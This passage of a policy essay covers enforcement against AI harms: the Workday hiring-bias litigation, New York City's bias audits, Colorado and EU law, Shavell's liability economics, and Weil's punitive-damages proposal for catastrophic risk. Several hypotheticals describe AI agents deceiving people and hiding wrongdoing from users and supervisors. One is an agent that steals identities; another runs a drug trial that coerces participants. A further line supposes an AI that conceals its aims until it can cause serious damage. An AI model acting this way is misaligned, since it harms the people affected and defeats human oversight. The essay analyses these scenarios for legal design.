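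The plaintiffs have won most of the legal arguments so far. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action, reasoning that the tool's effect on older people was a question they all shared. More than 15,000 have joined. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March 2026 she held that the federal age law protects job applicants from disparate impact, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite. In June she let claims under California law proceed. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she reasoned that under that law a vendor is directly liable for its own part in an employer's hiring. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that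 in July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately.

The plaintiffs have had much less success in getting evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in the same court ruled that Workday could withhold the results of its own bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday also didn't have to produce its customers' applicant data because, according to CDF Labor Law (2026), the customers own that data under Workday's standard contract. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. The plaintiffs did win access to reports that Workday files with the government about its own workforce.

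Workday used these gaps in November 2026, when it asked Judge Lin to break up the collective and refuse a wider class action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. Without ages, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants.

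Workday also argues that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing employers with and without the feature is a good way to look for bias, but the plaintiffs are the wrong sample because they joined the lawsuit after repeated rejections. They would probably report many rejections from both groups even if the feature was biased. A fair comparison would need the outcomes of all applicants, including those who got jobs.

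Some of the delay has other causes. In January 2026 Judge Lin questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could handle the case, and Law360 quotes her remark that they appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel". She will hear both sides on the collective and the class action on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of their bias tests so that the results stay confidential. The advice is sensible for a defendant, but companies are best placed to find the bias in their own systems, and those that follow the advice will have little reason to disclose it.

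### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to make this information public before any dispute began. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity each year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the tool (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The law does not forbid a tool with a bad ratio, but its drafters expected publicity, and the risk of a discrimination case under other laws, to push employers towards fairer tools.

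*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early test of the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
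|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or is used to overrule a human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet any of these conditions. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was not covered by it, a problem the paper calls "null compliance".

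Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These employers had a financial reason not to publish, because the fine for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.5 could help start a much more expensive lawsuit.

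Enforcement did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller's office said the city had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. The city had relied on complaints to enforce the law, though the people it was meant to protect did not know they had grounds to complain. The city has since agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

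### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado planned to go further with its 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, whether or not anyone had complained. That law never took effect. On 27 April 2026, a federal court order blocked its enforcement during a legal challenge (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement without the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

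The new law applies from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. It covers decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education, insurance, health care and public services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises its main duties:

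- Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an automated system that materially influences such a decision.
- After an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language.
- The person can correct factual errors in the data and ask for a meaningful human review.
- Developers and users of these systems must keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

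The attorney general enforces these duties but, until 2030, must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The law should solve one of the problems in the four-fifths example, since a rejected woman would learn that an algorithm had played a part, though not how it had treated the other 119 applicants.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) relies more on checks before sale. It classes AI for hiring, credit scoring and access to education as "high-risk". Before selling such a system, the developer must assess its risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and declare that the system meets the requirements. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027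 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

For hiring tools, the developer normally makes this assessment itself, and no authority has to approve the result. Like Local Law 144, and unlike a licence, the act therefore gives a large say in the result to the company with the most to lose from a bad one. Unlike New York City, however, European authorities will be able to demand the documentation and order a non-compliant system off the market.

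### The argument for a licence

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments should require approval before high-risk AI systems are used. In their view, reactive regulation has allowed foreseeable harms to vulnerable people who had little chance of a remedy. They would make developers demonstrate security, accuracy, non-discrimination, appropriateness for the task, and the ability to correct errors. They regard the EU's AI Act as a first attempt at such a licensing scheme, but want it to cover more uses and to make developers' justifications more open to outsiders.

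Mobley's case supports their diagnosis. After almost four years, his lawyers still lacked the data needed to measure the tool's effect on older applicants, and Workday had been able to keep its own tests confidential. Under a licensing system, missing data would count against the company that wanted to sell the tool.

A licence would be less reliable at preventing bias than this suggests. The impact ratio depends on who applies, which features the employer switches on and where it sets the cut-off, so a tool could pass a test on one group of applicants and fail at a particular company. The regulator would also have to choose a measure of fairness, and when groups differ in their underlying rates, some plausible measures conflict mathematically. Delaying a tool's approval would prolong bias if the human recruiters it would replace are more biased than the tool. A licensing agency would need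 to keep collecting results after approval, and an enforcer could use those results just as well without a licensing system.

### Closer to fraud than to speculative harm

Harm-based enforcement suits AI discrimination less well than fraud, but the case is closer to fraud than to speculative harm. Employers make the same kinds of decision thousands of times, so evidence of bias exists even when the victims can't see it. Investigators have an accepted way to measure that bias, and courts can compensate a group without identifying each person who lost out. The mismatch is mostly in how cases start, because a system that waits for complaints will miss most of the injuries.

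Legislators could fix that without licensing every hiring tool. They could require employers to keep records of outcomes by age, sex and race, give an enforcement agency access to those records, and let it investigate without a complaint. Connecticut has taken a smaller step. Since October 2026, Mills reports, employers there can't use an algorithm's involvement as a defence, and the state's civil rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. A company that wants credit for its tests would presumably have to show them to the commission, which gives it a reason not to withhold them under legal privilege.

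Better records would help only if someone used them. States and private plaintiffs now have to do more of the enforcement, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop relying on disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Late enforcement is also worse here than in most fraud cases, since back pay doesn't restore a career and a family needs somewhere to live during the years it takes to win a settlement. The case for requiring approval in advance is therefore strongest in housing and other essentials, where a wrongful refusal does the most damage before anyone can correct it.

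## Why does enforcement break down for unprecedented, irreversible harm?

Compensation for discrimination often arrives years late, but the victims are still alive to receive it, and most employers can afford to pay. After a catastrophe, the victims may be dead and the company may be unable to pay. In the 1980s Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when the threat of having to pay for harm controls a risk well and when direct rules work better. He was writing about private lawsuits, but much of his analysis also applies to public enforcers, because a company that can't afford damages can't afford an equally large fine.

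### Shavell's four determinants

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better:

1. Who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves safety decisions to the company, which is sensible if the company understands the danger better than the government does. A regulator that can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, so the safer ones spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones too little.
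2. Whether the injurer could pay for the harm.
3. Whether anyone would sue. Victims may be unable to trace an injury to its source, or the harm may be so thinly spread that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile.
4. Administrative cost. Liability costs nothing to run until someone gets hurt, whereas a regulator has to keep checking companies that may never hurt anyone. Lawsuits are expensive once they start, however. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, cites estimates that they cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

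The three kinds of AI harm compare as follows:

| Question | Fraud | Discrimination | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The company, which knows what its product can do | The company, if it tests for bias | The developer knows its model best, but may not know what the model can do |
| Can the injurer pay? | Often, though some small sellers can't | Usually | Not once the damage exceeds its assets |
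| Will anyone sue? | Usually | Often not, because victims see only a refusal | Uncertain, and impossible if no court survives |
| Is it cheaper to wait for harm? | Yes | Yes, although someone has to look for hidden harm | Yes, but the saving is tiny beside the possible loss |

After-the-fact enforcement works well for fraud in nearly every respect, and for discrimination it has trouble mainly with the third question. For catastrophe, it does badly on both payment and lawsuits.

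It is less clear whether companies or governments know more about the danger. Shavell's basic model assumes that each company knows how much harm it could do. Kolt (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that this is doubtful for AI, because new abilities often surprise the people who build the models. One model went from failing at logic and maths questions to near-perfect accuracy simply because its developers trained it for longer. Developers also find only the abilities they test for. This weakens the case for leaving safety to the company, but a government wouldn't necessarily know better. Governments probably know more about some of the dangers, such as how hard it is to make a particular pathogen. In an extension of Shavell's model, regulation does better when the true danger is much greater than companies believe.

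Regulation also works better when companies pose similar risks, since one standard then suits most of them. The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models may be similar enough for one standard to suit them, but the thousands of businesses that use those models are not.

### A fiftieth of the incentive

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, describes a company that chooses how much to spend on precautions, *x*, in order to minimise

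*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the company spends more, *q* is the chance that someone successfully sues, *h* is the harm, and *y* is the company's assets. If the suit succeeds, the company pays the smaller of *h* and *y*. Society wants the company to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h* instead, so the company has the right incentive only if it is certain to be sued successfully and can pay in full.

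Suppose a company with $200 billion in assets wants to release an AI model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. Assume for now that, if the damage occurs, a successful lawsuit is certain to follow.

- The expected harm is 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion.
- The company's expected liability is 0.001 × $200 billion = $0.2 billion.

The company's incentive to prevent the disaster is therefore a fiftieth of what it should be. A precaution that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would save society $5 billion in expected harm but the company only $0.1 billion. A company that cared only about money would not pay for it.

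*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability exactly like one that causes $30,000. In the same way, an AI company with $200 billion in assets has no financial reason to stop a $200 billion disaster from becoming a $10 trillion one. Shavell adds that companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause also take on too many dangerous activities. For example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because most of those losses would fall on other people.

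The incentive shrinks further if the company might escape liability. If a lawsuit has an even chance of succeeding, the company's expected liability falls to $0.1 billion, a hundredth of the expected harm. If the chance is one in ten, it falls to $0.02 billion, or one five-hundredth. Both odds are plausible, given how hard it can be to trace a harm to one AI system.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists have often treated inability to pay and escape from liability as one problem, although they are different and need different remedies. If a polluter has only a one-in-two chance of being held liable, a court can restore the right incentive by doubling the damages. Doubling the AI company's damages to $20 trillion would not improve its incentive, because the company has only $200 billion. Compulsory insurance, which Shavell (2005)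 examines in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, or punitive damages for smaller accidents might work better.

A company also has a stronger reason to take care under a negligence rule, where it pays nothing if it took proper care, than under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. Suppose a precaution costs $0.15 billion, halves the risk, and is all the care the law requires. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the company's expected bill by $0.1 billion, so the company refuses. Under negligence, it removes the whole $0.2 billion, so the company agrees. Neither rule would persuade it to spend $1 billion. A negligence rule also needs a court that can say what proper care was, which is difficult when no similar accident has happened before.

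Even a moderate loss of incentive can be dangerous. In Shavell's numerical example, people could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of damage. Someone who could cause $100,000 of damage should spend about $92 on precautions, leaving a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident. With only $60,000 in assets and an even chance of being sued, that person would spend about $80. Spending $12 less more than triples the chance of an accident, to about 1 in 3,000. In this example, a safety standard controls the risk better than liability does, and adding liability to the standard makes no difference. The AI company's assets would cover only 2 percent of the damage, compared with 60 percent in Shavell's example. How far the comparison holds for AI depends on how effectively extra spending reduces the danger, which is hard to measure.

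The people who run AI companies would also suffer in a catastrophe, and fear for their own lives might restrain them more than any court could. But they would bear a tiny share of the total harm, and each may believe that a rival would release a similar model anyway. Kolt argues that competition pushes leading developers to put performance ahead of safety, and that they are unlikely to pay for the harm their systems do to society.

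Shavell (2012), a later comparison of regulation and negligence, shows that waiting for harm is still the cheaper way to run a legal system, but this advantage is small when the harm is a catastrophe. If the model in the example were the only danger, supervising its developer at a cost of $1 billion would pay for itself by removing a tenth of the risk.

In Shavell's model, it is usually best to use both liability and regulation, because the threat of a lawsuit can persuade the more dangerous companies to do more than a general standard requires. Regulation alone is best only when lawsuits are so unlikely, or companies' assets so small, that liability adds nothing. Shavell also warns that the quality of safety rules depends on the authority that writes them, and that a company that obeys them still doesn't pay for the remaining risk.

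### Four separate problems

The shortage of money is only one reason enforcement might fail. People discussing catastrophe often treat it and three other reasons as one, although the four begin to apply at different levels of harm. In the table, "permanent loss of control" means that AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can ever stop or correct them.

| Problem | Large but survivable disaster | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
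|---|---|---|
| No prior case to prove from | Yes, until the first such disaster | Yes |
| No payment large enough | Yes, if the damage exceeds the company's assets | Yes |
| No repetition to learn from | Partly, because survivors can learn from the first disaster | Yes |
| No court or plaintiff left | No | Yes, or no court with the power to enforce its rulings |

Without a prior case, it is hard to prove anything before the first disaster. Kolt cites an experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system, and in less than six hours it designed the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons. The experiment was good evidence of danger, but it harmed no one. To act against a similar product under its unfairness power, the FTC would have to persuade a court that a laboratory result made injury likely, and the LabMD judges were sceptical of much more ordinary predictions.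 Precursor incidents, which are smaller events that share causes with a feared catastrophe, can supply some of the missing evidence. They help most when the connection between the small event and the large one is clear.

Inability to pay already affects ordinary fraud cases, as the Air AI settlement showed, so it isn't specific to novel harms. A large AI company could pay for much more damage before running out of money, but probably less than its accounts suggest. Much of its market value depends on the profits investors expect, and those expectations would collapse after a disaster. By the time victims won their case, a company once worth $200 billion might have far less to pay them.

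Without repeated cases, enforcers lose the second chances they get with fraud and cannot learn whether their methods work. Even a long period without a rare disaster is weak evidence that the risk is low. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of ten years without a disaster is 99 percent, and at 1 percent a year it is still about 90 percent. A decade without a disaster is therefore almost as likely under the higher risk, and a regulator would be seriously mistaken to treat it as proof of safety. A survivable disaster would at least provide evidence for the next case, but only after people had been harmed.

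If a disaster left no courts or no plaintiffs, the threat of liability would disappear. In Shavell's formula, *q* would be zero, so the company would minimise its costs by spending nothing on precautions against that outcome. A larger fine can't help, because it would still be multiplied by zero. The same could happen without physical destruction. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to take on more and more roles in the legal system. If people lost control of those agents, courts might continue to operate but be unable to hold anyone to account.

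Liability could still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly, because some precautions work against both small and large harms. A company that protects its model from thieves to avoid lawsuits over fraud also makes the model harder for a terrorist to steal. But those lawsuits would give the company reason to pay for only as much protection as the fraud warrants, and they would do nothing about dangers that have no smaller version.

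### The value of keeping options open

A very large harm can still be reversible. In 2010 automated trading contributed to a stock-market crash that wiped out about a trillion dollars, but prices recovered most of their losses within the hour. Investigators could then study what had happened, and exchanges could change their rules. If a harm is permanent, people lose whatever it destroyed and the chance to make a better choice once they know more.

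The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this second loss in 1974, using the example of whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that putting off the irreversible choice has extra value if better information may arrive later, even for a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes. Economists now call this extra value "option value".

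Suppose a new AI model would be worth $20 billion to society, but has a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would instead cause a permanent loss of $1 trillion. A year of testing would reveal the flaw but reduce the model's value by $2 billion.

- Releasing the model now is worth 0.99 × $20 billion − 0.01 × $1 trillion = $9.8 billion on average.
- Waiting, and releasing it only if it passes, is worth 0.99 × $18 billion = $17.8 billion.

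Waiting for the test is worth $8 billion more than immediate release, even though immediate release has a positive expected value and so would pass a simple comparison of costs and benefits. A test that never gave a false alarm would need to catch the flaw only about one time in five to justify the delay.

The argument for delay depends on the harm being irreversible and on people using the time to learn something. If someone could withdraw the model after the flaw had caused $50 billion of damage, immediate release would be worth $19.3 billion and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also be a mistake if the test revealed nothing, because society would lose nearly $2 billion and still face the same danger.

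Harm-based enforcement is poorly suited to protecting option value, the value of keeping choices open. An enforcer that waits for an injury lets the company make an irreversible release first, and no penalty can restore the lost options. An injunction could preserve them, but only if the enforcer can prove in time that the release is unlawful.

### Irreversible restrictions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for extra precautions against irreversible harm, while stressing that precautions can also have irreversible effects. If a restriction delays a medicine that AI would have helped discover, some patients will die before it arrives. Those deaths are as irreversible as deaths in an accident, but harder to trace to a decision.

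Restrictions might also do lasting damage to an industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that lawmakers have repeatedly responded to new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, with laws that protect established companies and discourage experiments. On this view, a later repeal might not undo the harm. A company that never started because it couldn't afford a licence doesn't appear when the licence requirement ends, and licensed companies will probably lobby to keep the requirement.

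This is a good reason for legislators to write restrictions carefully, but restrictions are generally easier to reverse than a catastrophe such as extinction, which nobody could undo. Colorado, for example, replaced its AI Act before the original took effect. Legislators can also give a restriction an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they vote to renew it. The difference is smaller for extreme measures, because an authority with enough power to stop AI development everywhere might be very hard to remove.

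Irreversibility alone therefore can't settle the question. A short delay to test for a plausible danger of extinction is easy to justify on these grounds, but a long ban on a useful product to prevent a small and doubtful harm is not, even if the harm would be permanent.

### Kolt's case for preparing in advance

Kolt applies much of this reasoning to AI through the idea of a black swan, a term the writer Nassim Taleb popularised. A black swan is an event that nobody expected, has extreme consequences, and seems easy to explain afterwards. Kolt calls such harms "algorithmic black swans" when they result from the widespread use of unsafe AI.

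The article finds three gaps in the rules that US and European authorities were proposing at the time. The authorities paid too little attention to general-purpose models, on which many other products depend. They neglected the spread of AI to people who would misuse it, for example in large cyberattacks, and largely overlooked damage to social and political institutions, such as worsening polarisation.

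Enforcement would fail for these dangers in different ways. A cyberattack on a power grid could cause more damage than the developer could pay for, but the victims would know they had been harmed and some would sue. Polarisation might harm millions of people so slightly and gradually that nobody would have a case worth bringing. Requiring companies to hold more money could help with the cyberattack but would do almost nothing about polarisation.

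Kolt proposes that regulators should:

- make it an explicit goal to anticipate and reduce large-scale harm;
- use several different methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason;
- choose methods that they can expand as AI spreads;
- keep trying new methods and checking whether they work;
- give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits.

Using several methods makes sense because fixing one of the four problems above may not fix the others. Giving more weight to the worst outcomes is more controversial. A regulator who did this only for AI accidents, and ignored the worst outcomes of restrictions, would be biased towards restriction. Extra weight also doesn't help a regulator estimate how likely a disaster is, and a big enough imagined loss could justify almost any rule.

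The term "black swan" also fits some of these dangers better than others. Kolt gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example, but notes that Taleb objected to calling it one. Experts had warned about pandemics for years, and many have warned about AI catastrophe too. A company can more easily defend itself against a negligence claim if nobody could have foreseen the harm, so public warnings weaken its defence. Approval before release also has a serious weakness when a danger really is unforeseen, because an authority can demand evidence only about dangers that someone has thought of.

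## Can liability be redesigned to reach catastrophe?

Liability fails for the largest disasters because payment comes due when the company can't pay or no court can collect. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, expects most of the harm from AI to come from such disasters, but thinks courts could collect the money earlier. Some AI systems will cause smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. After such an accident, the developer is still solvent and the courts are still open, so a court could make the developer pay for both the harm it caused and the catastrophe it risked.

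Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Weil, describes a framework of strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

### Why strict liability?

American courts already apply strict liability, under which taking care is no defence, to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite.

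For most other activities, the victim has to prove negligence, and courts define the question quite narrowly. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers similarly, asking whether they followed established safety practices but not whether they should have built the model at all. Since nobody knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, a developer could follow every established practice and still create a large risk.

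Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would apply strict liability to some AI harms. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides this from the user. The model's original developer would have to pay the victims if they showed that the law would hold a human liable for the same conduct, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

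Strict liability alone doesn't help when the company can't pay, and the punitive damages are supposed to fill that gap.

### The formula for punitive damages

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and conceals this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, totaling $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion), so each of the hundred participants receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

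In practice, some injuries would reveal more about the catastrophic risk than others. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, therefore gives a formula for the punitive damages *S* that a particular plaintiff should receive:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation.
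- *CT* is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for.
- *EP* is an elasticity, which measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, *EP* is 0.2.
- *EA* is the average elasticity for all the harms that the developer could pay for.

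Suppose the AI deceived only 50 of the participants, and the other 50 joined willingly but fell ill because the AI miscalculated their doses. Safeguards against deception would also make a catastrophe less likely, so *EP* is 1 for the first group. Better arithmetic would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so *EP* is 0.2 for the second group. The average, *EA*, is 0.6.

- Each deceived participant receives $2 billion × ($100,000 / $10 million) × (1 / 0.6), or about $33.3 million.
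- Each participant who got the wrong dose receives $2 billion × ($100,000 / $10 million) × (0.2 / 0.6), or about $6.7 million.

The total is still $2 billion, because the elasticities only determine how the plaintiffs divide the money. If all 100 had received the wrong dose, *EP* and *EA* would both be 0.2 and would cancel out. The developer would owe the full $2 billion for an accident that had little to do with the catastrophic risk. In a reply to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil addresses this with a separate condition. Punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large one. A court would have to apply that condition before using the formula.

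Weil's punitive damages could greatly increase a company's incentive to take precautions. The company in the previous section, with $200 billion in assets, had an expected liability of only $0.2 billion for an expected harm of $10 billion. If a smaller accident were certain to come first, punitive damages would raise that liability to about $10 billion. A $1 billion precaution that halved the risk would then save the company about $5 billion, so it would pay for the precaution. The damages would create this incentive even if the disaster were human extinction.

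### Does liability avoid the argument about how large the risk is?

Weil argues that liability is especially useful when experts disagree as much as they do about AI. Before a government can write safety rules or decide which models to approve, it needs some agreement on how large the danger is and how much to spend reducing it. Without that agreement, the rules may be far too weak or far too strict. To pass a liability law, legislators only have to agree that developers should pay for the harm they cause. Someone who thinks AI is safe should expect such a law to cost developers very little.

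This is a good argument for ordinary compensation, because a jury can count the injuries. It is weaker for punitive damages, because the jury has to estimate *N*, which the experts disagree about. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator would, after seeing how a particular system failed.

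Weil's rules limit that advantage. *N* is the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated when the company trained or released the model, given what the company knew or should have known. The accident can help investigators decide which dangers to examine, but the jury may not raise its estimate just because the accident happened. Weil suggests that specialists could test whether the model was capable of causing each type of catastrophe and, if so, how likely it was to do so. Adding up the results would give a minimum for *N*, since the specialists might not think of every danger.

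Experts can differ widely even about a technology they understand well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a 1981 study that used nuclear insurers' premiums to calculate how often the insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core. The answer was about once in 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. In the drug trial, a fifty-fold disagreement could mean damages of $2 billion or $40 million.

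### The case for a smaller role

Weil was responding to van der Merwe and colleagues, who see tort law as useful but "subsidiary". If they had to choose between lawsuits and regulation, they would probably choose regulation. They point out that judges sometimes consider liability for very large harms unfair and limit it. Cases can also take years or decades, and most viable claims settle before a court rules on them, so the law develops slowly.

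Their most important objection is that the company most eager to release a powerful model may be the one that most underestimates its risks. The threat of a lawsuit will have little effect on a company that doesn't expect an accident, whereas a safety rule applies whatever the company believes. They also worry that strict liability could discourage useful work, because developers would pay for all the harm they caused but receive only part of the benefit. They still want lawsuits alongside regulation, partly because the risk of paying damages gives companies another reason to obey the rules.

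Weil replies that legislators could announce the liability rules in advance instead of waiting for judges to develop them, and could subsidise the useful work directly. To counter overconfidence, he would make insurance compulsory, which would give a more cautious company, the insurer, a say in whether a model is released. A developer could release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to insure itself.

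Weil acknowledges that this is a hybrid of liability and regulation. It is very close to a licence, since the developer must satisfy an insurer, rather than a government agency, that the model is safe enough before releasing it. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Both want legislation and would accept some control before release. They disagree mainly about whether governments or markets are better at judging the danger.

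The proposal also faces legal obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and there is no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages well above nine times the compensation would rarely satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process, and those in the drug trial would be 200 times the compensation. Weil notes that some precedents allow high multiples. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the constitutional limit would still apply.

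### What if there are no warnings?

The proposal works only if precursor incidents happen and lead to lawsuits. The calculation for the $200 billion company assumed that a smaller accident was certain. If the chance were one in ten, punitive damages of $10 billion would have an expected cost of $1 billion, a tenth of the expected harm. The court would have to award $100 billion to restore the right incentive. The formula can produce this award if *CT* means the harm that someone would have expected in advance, which is smaller when an accident is unlikely. For the drug trial, Weil instead uses the actual harm and doesn't adjust for how likely it was.

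Adjusting the award works only if the company can pay it. If the chance of a smaller accident is below one in twenty, the right award for this company is more than $200 billion. That is more than it owns, so the original problem returns.

Some of the worst dangers might produce few warnings. An AI system that was good at hiding its aims could behave well until it was able to do serious damage. Weil concedes that the framework "wouldn't work very well" if companies expect warnings to be rare, but sees no strong reason to think they will be. AI agents' attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 lends this view some support, since it was a warning of this kind. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were more worried than developers, but much less if insurers also expected few claims, because they would then charge little for cover.

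### Suppressing the warnings

Companies might also suppress small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. Weil's proposal would make this more tempting, because the drug-trial accident would cost the developer $2.01 billion instead of $10 million. Weil accepts that liability could give companies "strong incentives to eliminate warning shots", and says this is why the elasticity matters so much.

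The formula provides some protection. Suppose the developer finds a fix that reduces the number of injured participants from 100 to 10 but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. *CT* falls to $1 million, and the remaining ten plaintiffs share the same $2 billion in punitive damages, so the developer saves only $9 million in compensation. But if it prevents every small accident, nobody can sue and it saves the $2 billion too. A developer that can't reduce the catastrophic risk cheaply therefore has a strong reason to eliminate the small accidents completely.

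Hiding evidence, unlike preventing accidents, does nothing to spare victims. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of lawsuits could discourage companies from investigating or recording dangers. They suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate and keep records, treat the records as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Strict liability would not be enough under Weil's proposal, because evidence that a company knew about a danger could still increase *N*. If courts counted what the company should have known, it would gain less from ignorance, but they would have to work out what a proper investigation would have found. A duty to report incidents would be a more direct solution, because it doesn't rely on the victims discovering what happened.

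Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that punitive damages would be such an indirect signal that companies might rather spend money on lawyers than on safety. The paper proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the risk of a disaster that no insurer would cover. The government would survey independent experts and developers about that risk, and pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. This method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in theory pays the most for honest answers.

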